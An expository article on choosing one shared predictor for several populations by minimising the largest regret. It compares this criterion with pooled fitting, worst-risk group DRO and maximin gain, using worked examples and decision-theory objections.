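# Choosing One Predictor for Several Populations by Minimising the Largest Regret

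## The problem: several populations and one predictor

Minimax-regret prediction is a way of choosing a single predictor for several populations in which the same inputs relate differently to the outcome. Each population has its own best predictor, and a shared predictor usually performs worse than that one. The shortfall is the shared predictor's regret for that population, and the minimax-regret predictor is the one whose largest regret is as small as possible. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed the method for data from many hospitals, transplant centres or trial sites. The obvious alternative is to pool all the records and fit one model, but that model can suit the largest sources and fit the others badly.

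*Validation of prediction models*, a study of 14,857 heart failure patients at 90 hospitals in Ontario, estimated how the probability of death within a year varied between hospitals for a patient with the same recorded characteristics. For 95 per cent of the hospitals, this probability was between 0.168 and 0.290. The hospitals differed in baseline risk, while the effects of the individual predictors hardly varied. If one risk score has to serve two hospitals at the ends of that range, a score of 0.168 for this patient is right at one and 0.122 too low at the other. The midpoint, 0.229, is off by 0.061 at each.

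Giving each hospital its own score is often the right choice. But a hospital that has just opened has no outcome records to fit one with, and a national scheme for allocating organs may have to treat patients with identical records alike, wherever they are.

### Risk, noise and regret

A population is one data-generating distribution of covariates $X$ (the recorded inputs) and a response $Y$ (the outcome to predict). Papers also call it a group, site, environment or domain. Number the populations $k = 1, \dots, K$ and write $E_k$ for an average over population $k$. The regression function of that population is the mean response at each covariate value:

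$$m_k(x) = E_k(Y \mid X = x).$$

In Ontario, $Y = 1$ if the patient dies within the year and $Y = 0$ otherwise. For the reference patient, $m_k$ is 0.168 at one of the two hospitals and 0.290 at the other.

A predictor $f$ turns covariates into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ scores the prediction against the response. The risk of $f$ in population $k$ is its expected loss there, $R_k(f) = E_k\,\ell(Y, f(X))$. The analyst picks $f$ from a model class $\mathcal F$, which might contain all linear functions of the covariates or everything that a certain neural network can represent. The regret of $f$ in population $k$, also called excess risk, is

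$$\text{Regret}_k(f) = R_k(f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal F} R_k(g).$$

The comparison predictor $g$ may differ between populations, but $f$ must be the same in all of them. The minimax-regret predictor is the $f$ in $\mathcal F$ that minimises the largest regret, $\max_k \text{Regret}_k(f)$. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, use this definition for observed groups. To apply it to data, they replace each expectation with the average over that group's records, and they find each group's best achievable loss by fitting a separate model to that group.

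With squared error, $\ell = (Y - f(X))^2$, the risk splits into two parts. Start from the identity

$$Y - f(X) = \bigl(Y - m_k(X)\bigr) + \bigl(m_k(X) - f(X)\bigr),$$

square both sides and average over population $k$. The cross term is twice the product of the two brackets. At any fixed covariate value the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero, because $m_k(x)$ is the mean response there. So the cross term vanishes, and

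$$R_k(f) = E_k\bigl(f(X) - m_k(X)\bigr)^2 + \sigma_k^2, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = E_k\bigl(Y - m_k(X)\bigr)^2.$$

The quantity $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise level. It does not involve $f$, so no predictor that uses these covariates can reduce it. If the model class is rich enough to contain $m_k$, the lowest risk in the class is exactly $\sigma_k^2$, and the subtraction leaves

$$\text{Regret}_k(f) = E_k\bigl(f(X) - m_k(X)\bigr)^2,$$

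the squared distance between the predictor and the population's regression function, averaged over that population's covariates.

A predictor can have the same regret in two populations but quite different risks, as happens at the two Ontario hospitals. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has noise level $p(1-p)$, which for the reference patient is 0.1398 at the first hospital and 0.2059 at the second. The midpoint score has a regret of 0.0037 at both, so its risks are 0.1435 and 0.2096. The difference in risk comes entirely from noise.

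When the model class contains only linear predictors, the subtraction removes the error from any curvature that the best linear fit misses, as well as the noise. Mo and colleagues write $\beta_k$ for the least-squares coefficients in population $k$ and $\Sigma_k = E_k(XX^{\mathsf T})$ for the second moments of its covariates. The regret of a coefficient vector $\theta$ is then $(\theta - \beta_k)^{\mathsf T} \Sigma_k (\theta - \beta_k)$, whether or not the true regression function is linear. A small regret therefore means that $\theta$ is close to the best linear predictor for that population, which may itself predict poorly.

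### Why a richer model does not remove the conflict

It is tempting to treat the disagreement between hospitals as a modelling failure that a more flexible method would repair. But every predictor, however flexible, returns one number at a given covariate value $x$. If $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ lie a distance $d(x)$ apart, the distances from $f(x)$ to each of them add up to at least $d(x)$, and the average of their squares is at least $d(x)^2/4$. Suppose that both populations have the same covariate distribution and that the model class contains both regression functions. Averaging over the covariates then gives, for every $f$,

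$$\max_k \text{Regret}_k(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac14\, E\bigl(m_1(X) - m_2(X)\bigr)^2.$$

Enlarging the class further does not change this bound, and neither does collecting more data. Extra data would give a more precise estimate of how much the two populations differ, but it would not reduce that difference.

If the predictor receives the population's identity as an input, it can return $m_1(x)$ in the first population and $m_2(x)$ in the second, and both regrets fall to zero. A new covariate that accounts for the difference has the same effect. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes changes in the covariate-response relationship, which it describes as prevalent in tabular data, to missing variables and hidden confounders. If some Ontario hospitals admit patients who are sicker in ways that the mortality model does not include, recording severity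 better would narrow the range of 0.168 to 0.290.

Some differences between populations are harder to account for because no covariate describing the patient captures them. For example, Zhang, Huang and Imai (2024) point out in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* that trial sites can differ in the details of the treatment.

### Changed covariates and changed relationships

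Two populations can differ in their covariate distributions, in the relationship between covariates and response, or in both. The first difference is covariate shift, and *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) calls the second conditional shift. The two shifts affect a shared predictor quite differently.

Covariate distributions vary considerably even between similar institutions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the example of a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres. Across the nine largest centres, mean patient age ranged from 43 to 56 years and median lesion diameter from 49 to 70 millimetres. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) builds realistic tests of the same kind of shift by selecting American hospitals whose intensive-care patients are younger or older than average, or differ in ethnicity.

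If that is the only difference, and the model class contains the common regression function, there is no conflict because that function has zero regret in every population. With enough data, fitting one model to the pooled data finds it. A conflict can still appear when the class is too small. Suppose the response is $x^2$ in two populations, with covariates clustered around 0 in one and around 1 in the other. The best straight line is nearly flat in the first and has a slope near 2 in the second, so no single line is best for both. A richer model helps here, since a quadratic fits both populations exactly.

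If the relationship between the predictors and the outcome differs between populations, one model generally can't be the best for all of them. *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* tested a model for children receiving kidney transplants on cohorts from other countries and found that performance fell. The coefficients re-estimated on the new data differed significantly from the original ones. A changed relationship would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in the patients alone if the model leaves out curvature or interactions.

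In the ovarian study, 26 per cent of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, against 10 per cent elsewhere. Oncology centres may see more patients whose recorded features suggest cancer, or patients with the same recorded features may be at higher risk there. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the outcome rates alone. Only the second is a problem for a sufficiently flexible shared predictor.

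### Where the criterion comes from

The idea is older than machine learning. The statistician Abraham Wald set out a general theory of statistical decisions in a 1939 paper. According to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*, the paper defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. A minimax rule minimises the largest expected loss over all the states of the world that the decision-maker thinks possible.

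Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's work in 1951, objected to applying this rule to raw losses. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, recounts that Savage called it "ultrapessimistic", because in some problems no amount of evidence would change what the decision-maker did. Savage's alternative reading measures loss in each state from the best that anyone could have achieved in that state. If $w(c, s)$ is the welfare from action $c$ in state $s$, the rule becomes

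$$\min_c \max_s \Bigl( \max_d w(d, s) - w(c, s) \Bigr).$$

This is the largest-regret criterion defined above, with populations as the states, predictors as the actions and negative risk as the welfare. Manski adds that using raw welfare and using regret lead to the same choice when the best attainable welfare is the same in every state. With squared error and a rich model class, this means that the noise level is the same in every population.

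Economists adopted the regret version for choosing treatments. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, considered a planner who has data from a randomised experiment and must assign treatments to people with different covariates. The paper bounds the largest regret of rules that give each person the treatment that worked best among similar participants, and uses the bounds to work out how large a sample must be to justify conditioning on more covariates. This problem differs from one with several known populations whose responses conflict, because the planner is uncertain how people respond to treatment.

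Agarwal and Zhang (2022) extended the criterion to general-purpose learning in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They start from a single training distribution and a family of ways to reweight it, and look for a predictor with low regret under every reweighting. Mo and colleagues instead start from groups already labelled in the data. They apply the criterion to 41,799 kidney-transplant patients from 100 American centres, each with between 210 and 1,255 patients. Zhang and colleagues applied it to treatment effects, where the goal is to predict the difference between a person's outcomes with and without treatment, which nobody observes directly.

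"Regret" has a second meaning in online learning, where a learner makes a sequence of predictions and may revise its predictor after each round. Regret there is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. In the multi-population problem, by contrast, the predictor stays fixed and the benchmark changes from one population to the next. Agarwal and Zhang's paper uses both meanings, because its training procedure uses a "no-regret learner" in the online sense to minimise the largest regret across populations.

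### A running example

Three populations share one covariate $X$ with mean 0 and variance 1. In each population, the mean response is a line through the origin, and the three slopes are 1, 2 and 5. The model class contains every predictor of the form $\theta x$, so it includes all three regression functions. Since $E(X^2) = 1$, the squared distance between $\theta x$ and the line $\beta_k x$ is $(\theta - \beta_k)^2$.

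| Population | Slope | Noise variance | Share of training data | Risk of $\theta x$ | Regret of $\theta x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 60% | $(\theta - 1)^2 + 9$ | $(\theta - 1)^2$ |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 30% | $(\theta - 2)^2 + 1$ | $(\theta - 2)^2$ |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 10% | $(\theta - 5)^2 + 1$ | $(\theta - 5)^2$ |

At the arbitrary value $\theta = 2.5$, the risks for populations 1, 2 and 3 are 11.25, 1.25 and 7.25. Population 1 has the largest risk, but 9 of its 11.25 is noise, so its regret is only 2.25. Population 3 has a lower risk but the largest regret, 6.25. Because only a tenth of the training records come from population 3, fitting a predictor to the pooled data would give its regret little weight.

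## Choosing what to minimise: average risk, worst risk, gain over a baseline or regret

An analyst with records from several populations can choose a shared predictor by its average risk, its largest risk, its smallest gain over a baseline, or its largest regret. These criteria all select the same predictor when there is only one population, but usually select different ones when there are more. In the running example, they select slopes of 1.7, 2, 1 and 3, respectively.

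### The four objectives

Let $\pi_k$ be population $k$'s share of the training data, and let $f_0$ be a baseline predictor that the analyst fixes in advance.

| Predictor | Objective |
|---|---|
| Pooled | $\min_f \sum_k \pi_k R_k(f)$ |
| Worst-risk | $\min_f \max_k R_k(f)$ |
| Baseline-gain | $\max_f \min_k \{R_k(f_0) - R_k(f)\}$ |
| Minimax-regret | $\min_f \max_k \{R_k(f) - \min_g R_k(g)\}$ |

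Minimising the average risk is ordinary model fitting on the combined records. Minimising the worst risk is the aim of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014) proposed fitting linear models by maximising the smallest gain over a baseline that always predicts zero. If the response has mean zero in every population, this gain is the variance the predictor explains, so the method is also called maximin explained variance.

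Maximising the smallest gain is the same as minimising the largest value of $R_k(f) - R_k(f_0)$. The last three objectives therefore share one form,

$$\min_f \max_k \bigl\{R_k(f) - c_k\bigr\},$$

and differ only in the offset $c_k$. It is zero for worst risk, the baseline's risk for the gain criterion, and the lowest attainable risk for regret. None of these offsets depends on $f$. Subtracting them from an average would lower it by a constant and leave the best predictor unchanged, so the pooled predictor minimises average regret as well as average risk. In a maximum, however, the offsets decide which population counts as the worst off. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, use this to fit a forest to any of the three criteria with the same optimisation routine, changing only the constant.

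### The running example solved

The three populations have slopes of 1, 2 and 5; noise variances of 9, 1 and 1; and training shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

The pooled slope minimises $0.6(\theta-1)^2 + 0.3(\theta-2)^2 + 0.1(\theta-5)^2$ plus a constant, so it equals the weighted mean of the slopes, $0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7$.

Population 3 has the largest risk when $\theta$ is small, and population 1 has it when $\theta$ is large. The worst risk is lowest where these two risks are equal. Setting $(\theta-1)^2 + 9 = (\theta-5)^2 + 1$ gives $8\theta = 16$, so the slope is 2.

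The zero baseline has risk $\beta_k^2 + \sigma_k^2$ in population $k$, so the gain over it is $\beta_k^2 - (\theta-\beta_k)^2 = 2\beta_k\theta - \theta^2$. For positive $\theta$, the gain is smallest in population 1, where it equals $2\theta - \theta^2$ and peaks at $\theta = 1$. A negative $\theta$ does worse than the baseline in every population.

The largest regret always occurs at one of the two extreme slopes, 1 or 5, and the regrets there are equal when $\theta = 3$, the midpoint of the two slopes.

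| Predictor | Slope | Regret, pop. 1 | Regret, pop. 2 | Regret, pop. 3 | Risk, pop. 1 | Risk, pop. 2 | Risk, pop. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 10.89 | 9.49 | 1.09 | 11.89 |
| Worst-risk | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Baseline-gain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Minimax-regret | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 5 |

Scoring each predictor on all the criteria gives the following, with averages weighted by training share.

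| Predictor | Average risk | Average regret | Largest risk | Smallest gain over zero | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | **7.21** | **1.41** | 11.89 | 0.51 | 10.89 |
| Worst-risk | 7.30 | 1.50 | **10** | 0 | 9 |
| Baseline-gain | 7.70 | 1.90 | 17 | **1** | 16 |
| Minimax-regret | 8.90 | 3.10 | 13 | −3 | **4** |

Each predictor does best on its own criterion, by definition. The pooled predictor's largest regret, 10.89, is on population 3, which supplies a tenth of the records. The minimax-regret predictor lowers the largest regret to 4 but more than doubles the average regret, from 1.41 to 3.1. Population 1, which supplies most of the data, accounts for most of that increase. Its risk rises to 13, which is higher than the risk of 10 from ignoring the covariate and always predicting zero.

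### Training shares and the pooled predictor

If populations 1 and 3 exchange shares, so that population 3 supplies 60 per cent of the records, the pooled slope moves from 1.7 to 3.7 and the other three slopes do not change. This sensitivity is useful if the training shares match the mix of people the predictor will serve, because the pooled predictor then has the lowest average loss for that mix. But the shares may instead reflect which hospitals started keeping electronic records first.

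One remedy is to give every population equal weight. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) calls this average the utilitarian objective and worst risk the egalitarian one. In the running example, equal weights give a slope of 2.67 and a largest regret of 5.44, which is half that of the pooled predictor but still above 4. The slope also depends on how the analyst divides the data into populations. If population 1 kept its records in two registries and each counted as a population, the equally weighted slope would fall to 2.25. The three maximum-based slopes would stay the same, because duplicating a population does not change the maximum.

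Manoj and Patel also study compromises between the two objectives. They raise each population's risk to the power $p/2$ and average the results. At $p=2$ this is the equally weighted average. As $p$ grows, the largest risk counts for more, and in the limit only it matters. These compromises use risk rather than regret, so for $p$ above 2 they depend on noise levels, as worst risk does.

### Noise and the worst-risk predictor

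Let the noise variance in population 1 be $s$ instead of 9, and change nothing else. Equating the risks of populations 1 and 3 now gives

$$\theta = \frac{25 - s}{8} \qquad \text{for } s \le 17.$$

When $s = 1$, all three populations are equally noisy and the worst-risk slope is 3, the same as the minimax-regret slope. The worst-risk slope falls to 2 at $s = 9$ and to 1, population 1's own slope, at $s = 17$. There the risk in population 1 is 17, all of it noise, and the risk in population 3 is $16 + 1 = 17$. Any other slope would raise the risk in population 1 and therefore the maximum. This is also true for every larger $s$, so the slope stays at 1. The predictor then has a regret of 16 in population 3, although the relationships it is meant to capture are the same as at $s = 1$.

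Mo and colleagues give the general condition for linear predictors. The worst-risk coefficients equal those of population $k$ when

$$\sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \max_{l \ne k} \Bigl\{ (\beta_k - \beta_l)^{\mathsf T} \Sigma_l (\beta_k - \beta_l) + \sigma_l^2 \Bigr\},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the risk of the best linear predictor in population $k$. In words, population $k$ must be at least as hard to predict with its own best coefficients as every other population is with those same coefficients. The summary table in their paper prints a minimum in place of the maximum, but their text has it right. With the minimum, the threshold for population 1 would be 2 rather than 17. A noise variance of 9 would then be enough to give a slope of 1, and we have seen that the slope is 2.

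The paper proves that no single population determines the minimax-regret answer on its own unless all the populations agree. The same table suggests that the minimax-regret coefficients can match one population's only if all the populations agree, which is too strong. Slopes of 1, 3 and 5 give an answer of 3, but the slopes 1 and 5 determine it, and the middle population's slope happens to be their midpoint.

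With two populations that share a covariate distribution, the pull of noise has a simple formula. Write $D = E(m_1(X) - m_2(X))^2$ for the squared distance between the regression functions, and suppose that the model class contains all their weighted averages. The worst-risk predictor is $q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_2$ with

$$q = \frac12 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}{2D},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The noisier population gets more weight, even though no predictor can reduce its noise. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, print this formula with $D$ in the denominator instead of $2D$. Equating the two risks shows that the factor of 2 belongs there. For populations 1 and 3 of the running example, $D = 16$ and $q = 0.75$, which gives the slope of 2 found above.

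Noise levels can differ for reasons unrelated to the patients. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups that record different medical tests. If two hospitals serve the same population and one records extra tests, its lowest attainable loss is no higher than the other's, provided its model can ignore them. The hospital with fewer tests may therefore have the larger loss even when both use their best available models. The paper concludes that comparing absolute losses is fair only between groups with equal lowest attainable losses, and it minimises the largest excess loss instead.

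Minimising the worst risk is also difficult for treatment effects, where the noise level is the variance of the individual effect among people with the same covariates. Zhang and colleagues point out that data generally cannot identify this variance, because nobody observes the same person both treated and untreated. Minimising the worst risk therefore has no general solution that an analyst could compute from trial data, since the worst risk includes this variance, but the variance cancels out of the regret.

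Minimising the worst risk does not always lead to large regret. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study a single training population and a future one that may differ from it by a limited amount, measured by how far the data points would have to move to turn one into the other. For very small shifts, minimising the worst risk attains the best possible rate for regret, as do many simpler methods. For shifts of a fixed size, they prove that its regret can exceed the best possible by factors that depend on the dimension of the problem, while minimising the largest regret avoids this loss. Their setting has no labelled groups, so these factors do not carry over to several hospitals.

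### The baseline and the gain criterion

The baseline-gain predictor depends on the choice of $f_0$, but not on shares or noise. Zhang and colleagues, who call the criterion minimax relative risk, derive the solution for treatment effects under squared error, and the algebra is the same for ordinary prediction. When all risks refer to one covariate distribution and the model class is convex and contains every population's regression function, the solution is the point in the convex hull of the regression functions closest to the baseline. If the baseline is in the hull, the solution is the baseline itself.

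In the running example, the hull is the interval of slopes from 1 to 5. Maximising the guaranteed improvement over a baseline slope of 0 gives a slope of 1, and a baseline of 6 gives 5. If the baseline is the pooled slope of 1.7, the method returns 1.7.

To see why, write the gain of $f$ over $f_0$ in population $k$ as

$$2E\bigl[(m_k - f_0)(f - f_0)\bigr] - E(f-f_0)^2.$$

If $f_0$ is in the hull, it is a weighted average of the $m_k$. Averaging the gains with the same weights removes the first term and leaves $-E(f-f_0)^2$, which is negative unless $f$ equals $f_0$. Any change from the baseline therefore makes the predictor worse in at least one population. So if a hospital network's current risk score is already a weighted average of the best scores for its members, this criterion cannot improve it.

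With the usual zero baseline, the answer is zero whenever the hull contains zero. Mo and colleagues note that this happens if the covariates predict nothing in even one population, however well they predict in the others. It can also happen when effects have opposite signs in different populations. For example, slopes of −1 and 5 lead to a prediction of zero for everyone. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard a zero answer as a warning that a standard regression would probably mislead, because its predictions could be negatively correlated with the response in some population. This warning is useful, but the analyst still needs another criterion to obtain a nonzero predictor.

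### Adding a common effect to every population

A method is regression-equivariant if adding the same linear effect $X^{\mathsf T}\delta$ to every response, in every population, changes the fitted coefficients by exactly $\delta$. The pooled, worst-risk and minimax-regret predictors have this property because adding $\delta$ to a predictor's coefficients cancels the change in the responses, so every prediction error, risk and regret stays the same. The zero-baseline method lacks it because its baseline stays at zero when the responses change.

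Mo and colleagues illustrate this with two populations whose slopes are 1 and −1, for a covariate with mean zero and variance 1. Both the gain criterion and the regret criterion give a slope of 0. Now add a common effect $\delta$, so that the slopes become $\delta + 1$ and $\delta - 1$. The minimax-regret slope is $\delta$. The baseline-gain slope stays at 0 until $\delta$ exceeds 1 in either direction, and then it follows one unit behind:

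| Common effect $\delta$ | Population slopes | Minimax-regret slope | Baseline-gain slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 2 | 3 | 2 |

Under the regret criterion, both populations bind at every value of $\delta$, because only the difference between them matters. Under the gain criterion, both bind when $\delta$ is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, only the population with the slope nearer zero binds.

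This can matter for a routine decision about how to code the response. Suppose two clinics want to predict a patient's blood pressure at follow-up from the first reading, with both measured as deviations from their means. The best slope is 0.6 at one clinic and 0.9 at the other, and the zero-baseline method picks 0.6. An analyst could instead predict the change since the first reading and then add that reading back. The best slopes for the change are −0.4 and −0.1, and the method picks −0.1, which gives a slope of 0.9 for follow-up pressure. If the first readings have the same variance at both clinics, minimax regret gives 0.75 under either coding. An analyst who uses the gain criterion should therefore choose the response so that predicting zero is a serious alternative.

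### How much the other criteria lose

The minimax-regret predictor comes with a limit on how much guaranteed gain it gives up. Let $V^*$ be the best smallest gain over zero that any predictor attains, and let $R^*$ be the minimax regret. For linear predictors and populations with a common $\Sigma_k$, Mo and colleagues prove that

$$V^* - \min_k \text{Gain}_k(f_{\text{regret}}) \;\le\; R^*.$$

The predictor that minimises the largest regret has regret at most $R^*$ in every population, so its gain in each is at most $R^*$ below the largest gain possible there. No predictor's smallest gain can exceed the largest gain possible in the population where that limit is lowest. The regret-minimising predictor's smallest gain is therefore at most $R^*$ below the best smallest gain any predictor can achieve.

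In the running example $V^* = 1$ and $R^* = 4$, so the minimax-regret predictor's smallest gain could be as low as −3, which is worse than the baseline, and it is exactly −3. If we add 10 to every slope, $R^*$ remains 4 but $V^*$ rises to $11^2 = 121$, so the predictor gains at least 117 in every population. The choice between the two criteria then makes little practical difference.

The same argument works for worst risk. A predictor's risk in each population is the lowest attainable risk there plus its regret, so the largest risk of the minimax-regret predictor is at most $R^*$ above the smallest value any predictor can achieve. In the running example, its largest risk is 13 and the smallest achievable is 10. The worst-risk predictor has a weaker guarantee on regret. When the noise variance in population 1 is 17, that predictor's largest regret is 16, four times the minimum. Agarwal and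 Zhang obtain the same ratio in an example with biased coins.

### What the rival criteria are for

Meinshausen and Bühlmann wanted to find effects that hold in every part of a large, inhomogeneous dataset. In their example, two independent covariates have variance 1. The first always has coefficient 1, while the coefficient of the second, $\eta$, varies evenly between −4 and 6. The pooled coefficients are (1, 1), which also minimise the largest regret, at 25. But their gain over predicting zero is $2\eta$, which ranges from −8 to 12. The baseline-gain coefficients, which maximise the smallest gain, are (1, 0). They keep the common effect and drop the unstable one, so they gain exactly 1 whatever $\eta$ is, but their largest regret is 36. For someone forecasting exchange rates, one of the paper's applications, a small but dependable gain over predicting no movement may well be worth more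 than closeness to the best forecast for each period.

*Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) builds on this reading. If a covariate's coefficient has the same sign in every population, its baseline-gain coefficient is not zero, because a weighted average of numbers with the same sign keeps that sign. The converse does not hold in general, although the paper also treats a nonzero coefficient as evidence that the effect has the same sign in every population. For example, if two populations have coefficients (1, −1) and (3, 2), again with independent covariates of variance 1, the point nearest zero on the line between them is about (1.15, −0.77). The second covariate therefore has a negative baseline-gain coefficient, although its effect is positive in one population.

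Meinshausen and Bühlmann also considered the regret criterion and rejected it because a small group with unusual coefficients can change the answer drastically. Adding a fourth population of any size with slope 11 to the running example raises the minimax-regret slope from 3 to 6 but leaves the baseline-gain slope at 1. Adding a population never moves the baseline-gain predictor farther from zero. With several covariates, a corrupted dataset can still change the balance between the coefficients or shrink the predictor until it is useless, but it cannot make the predictions larger overall. This limit is an advantage when the analyst doubts the quality of some sources.

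The gain criterion is also easier to compute when the analyst has prior knowledge about a future population, for example that its mixture weights lie near a certain guess. Wang and colleagues show that the baseline-gain predictor can still be found by solving a standard quadratic programme under any convex restriction on the weights. The minimax-regret problem under such restrictions is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. However, Zhang and colleagues give an explicit solution for simple restrictions where the set of allowed weights has finitely many corners, such as a cap on the weight of any one site.

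Group DRO is instead meant to keep the absolute loss low in every group. Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In one of their datasets, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3 per cent of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group. A task like this has little noise. If one classifier can recognise the birds against any background, the lowest attainable risk is close to zero in every group, and the largest risk nearly equals the largest regret.

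Worst risk is also the right criterion when the harm depends on the total error, whatever its source. Suppose a regulator approves a predictor only if its risk is at most 10 in every population. In the running example, only a slope of 2 qualifies. The regulator would reject the minimax-regret slope because its risk is too high in population 1, even though most of the error there is unavoidable.

Agarwal and Zhang, who advocate regret, give a case in which they think worst risk arguably makes the better choice. Three predictors have these risks in two populations, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number:

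| Predictor | Risk, pop. 1 | Risk, pop. 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | $0.5 + \varepsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5 + \varepsilon$ | $0.5 + \varepsilon$ |

The regret criterion selects $f_2$, which lowers the risk by $\varepsilon$ in the first population and raises it by 0.5 in the second. Worst risk selects $f_3$. The regret criterion does badly here because it depends only on the maximum, and worst risk can fail in the same way. For example, if one predictor had risks 0.9 and 0.1 and another had risks $0.9 - \varepsilon$ and 0.8, worst risk would select the second predictor.

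## Deciding whether the largest regret is the right target

Minimising the largest regret is worth considering only when simpler options are unsuitable. The simplest is to use a separate predictor for each population.

### When to use another criterion

If the analyst will know which population each person belongs to, and may use that information, each population can have its own predictor. These predictors may not need much data. In the running example, a slope fitted to ten records from population 3 has an expected regret of about 0.1, the noise variance divided by the number of records. The minimax-regret slope has a regret of 4 on that population.

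With many covariates and few records, separate fits become unreliable, and maintaining many models may be expensive for a hospital. A partly shared predictor is an alternative. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* trains networks in which each group of patients has its own first stage, which converts that group's medical tests into a common set of features. All groups share the last stage. On 128,680 breast-exam records, in groups of 65 to 73,040, the largest group loss was 1.05 with this design and 1.29 with separate models. On four cardiology hospitals with no tests in common, separate models did slightly better, with a largest loss of 0.626 against 0.635. Neither difference was statistically significant.

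If instead everyone must share one predictor but the analyst knows the future mix of populations, the natural target is average risk weighted by the future shares. If populations 1, 2 and 3 will supply 20, 30 and 50 per cent of future cases, the best slope is 3.3, whatever the shares in the training data. Averaging assumes that a gain for one population makes up for an equal loss in another.

Worst risk is the right target when the loss must stay under a fixed limit in every population, as in the earlier regulator example. Minimising it also shows whether the limit is feasible. In the running example, neither a shared slope nor separate slopes can meet a limit of 8, because population 1 has a noise variance of 9. Meeting that limit would require better covariates.

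Regret is the best fit when the future mix is unknown, noise levels differ, and each population has a claim to a predictor close to its own best. Planners of large public projects are often in a similar position. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes how Britain's electricity network operator uses the criterion, under the name "least worst regret", to help choose which parts of the grid to reinforce. The criterion doesn't require probabilities for the future scenarios, which helps a public body avoid suspicions of favouritism. Costs that are the same whatever the planner decides also cancel when regret is calculated, much as noise does in prediction.

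Anderson and Zachary compare the two minimax rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost independently between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost gives an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gives 0.329. Always choosing the option with the lowest average cost gives 0.325, the lowest possible value. These problems are artificial, but in them minimising the largest regret raises the average cost very little above that minimum.

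### Objections from decision theory

A predictor's regret depends on the other predictors in the model class, because the class determines the lowest attainable risk. In Agarwal and Zhang's three-predictor example, the regret criterion selects $f_2$ even though $f_3$ looks better. The lowest risk is 0 in population 1, from $f_1$, and 0.4 in population 2, from $f_3$. If $f_1$ is removed, which would not be selected by either regret or worst risk, the lowest risk in population 1 rises to 0.5, from $f_2$, and the regrets change as follows.

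| Predictor | Regrets in pops. 1 and 2, full class | Largest | Regrets without $f_1$ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 and 0.6 | 0.6 | – | – |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | **0.5** | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | $0.5+\varepsilon$ and 0 | $0.5+\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ and 0 | $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ |

The criterion now selects $f_3$ by a wide margin, although the risks of $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the same as before.

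Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. According to Manski, Chernoff considered it very serious that withdrawing an undesirable option could change the choice among the others. Minimising the largest regret therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimising average risk or worst risk satisfies it, because a predictor's risk does not depend on which other predictors are available.

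The failure also lets people manipulate the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in some scenario, adding another option with suitable costs can make the first option the minimax-regret choice. For example, a company selling $f_2$ to a hospital network that is also considering $f_3$ could win the contract by submitting $f_1$ as well.

Comparisons between pairs of predictors can even form a cycle. Suppose predictors $a$, $b$ and $c$ have risks of (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) in three populations. If only two are available at a time, $b$ beats $a$, $c$ beats $b$, and $a$ beats $c$, each time with a largest regret of 1 against 2. An analyst who eliminated candidates in pairs would get a winner that depended on the order of the comparisons, although all three tie when they are available together.

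Manski replies that breaking an axiom matters only if it lowers welfare. When the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. $f_2$ has this guarantee only because its risk in population 1 is $\varepsilon$ below that of $f_3$, so the guarantee is worth very little here.

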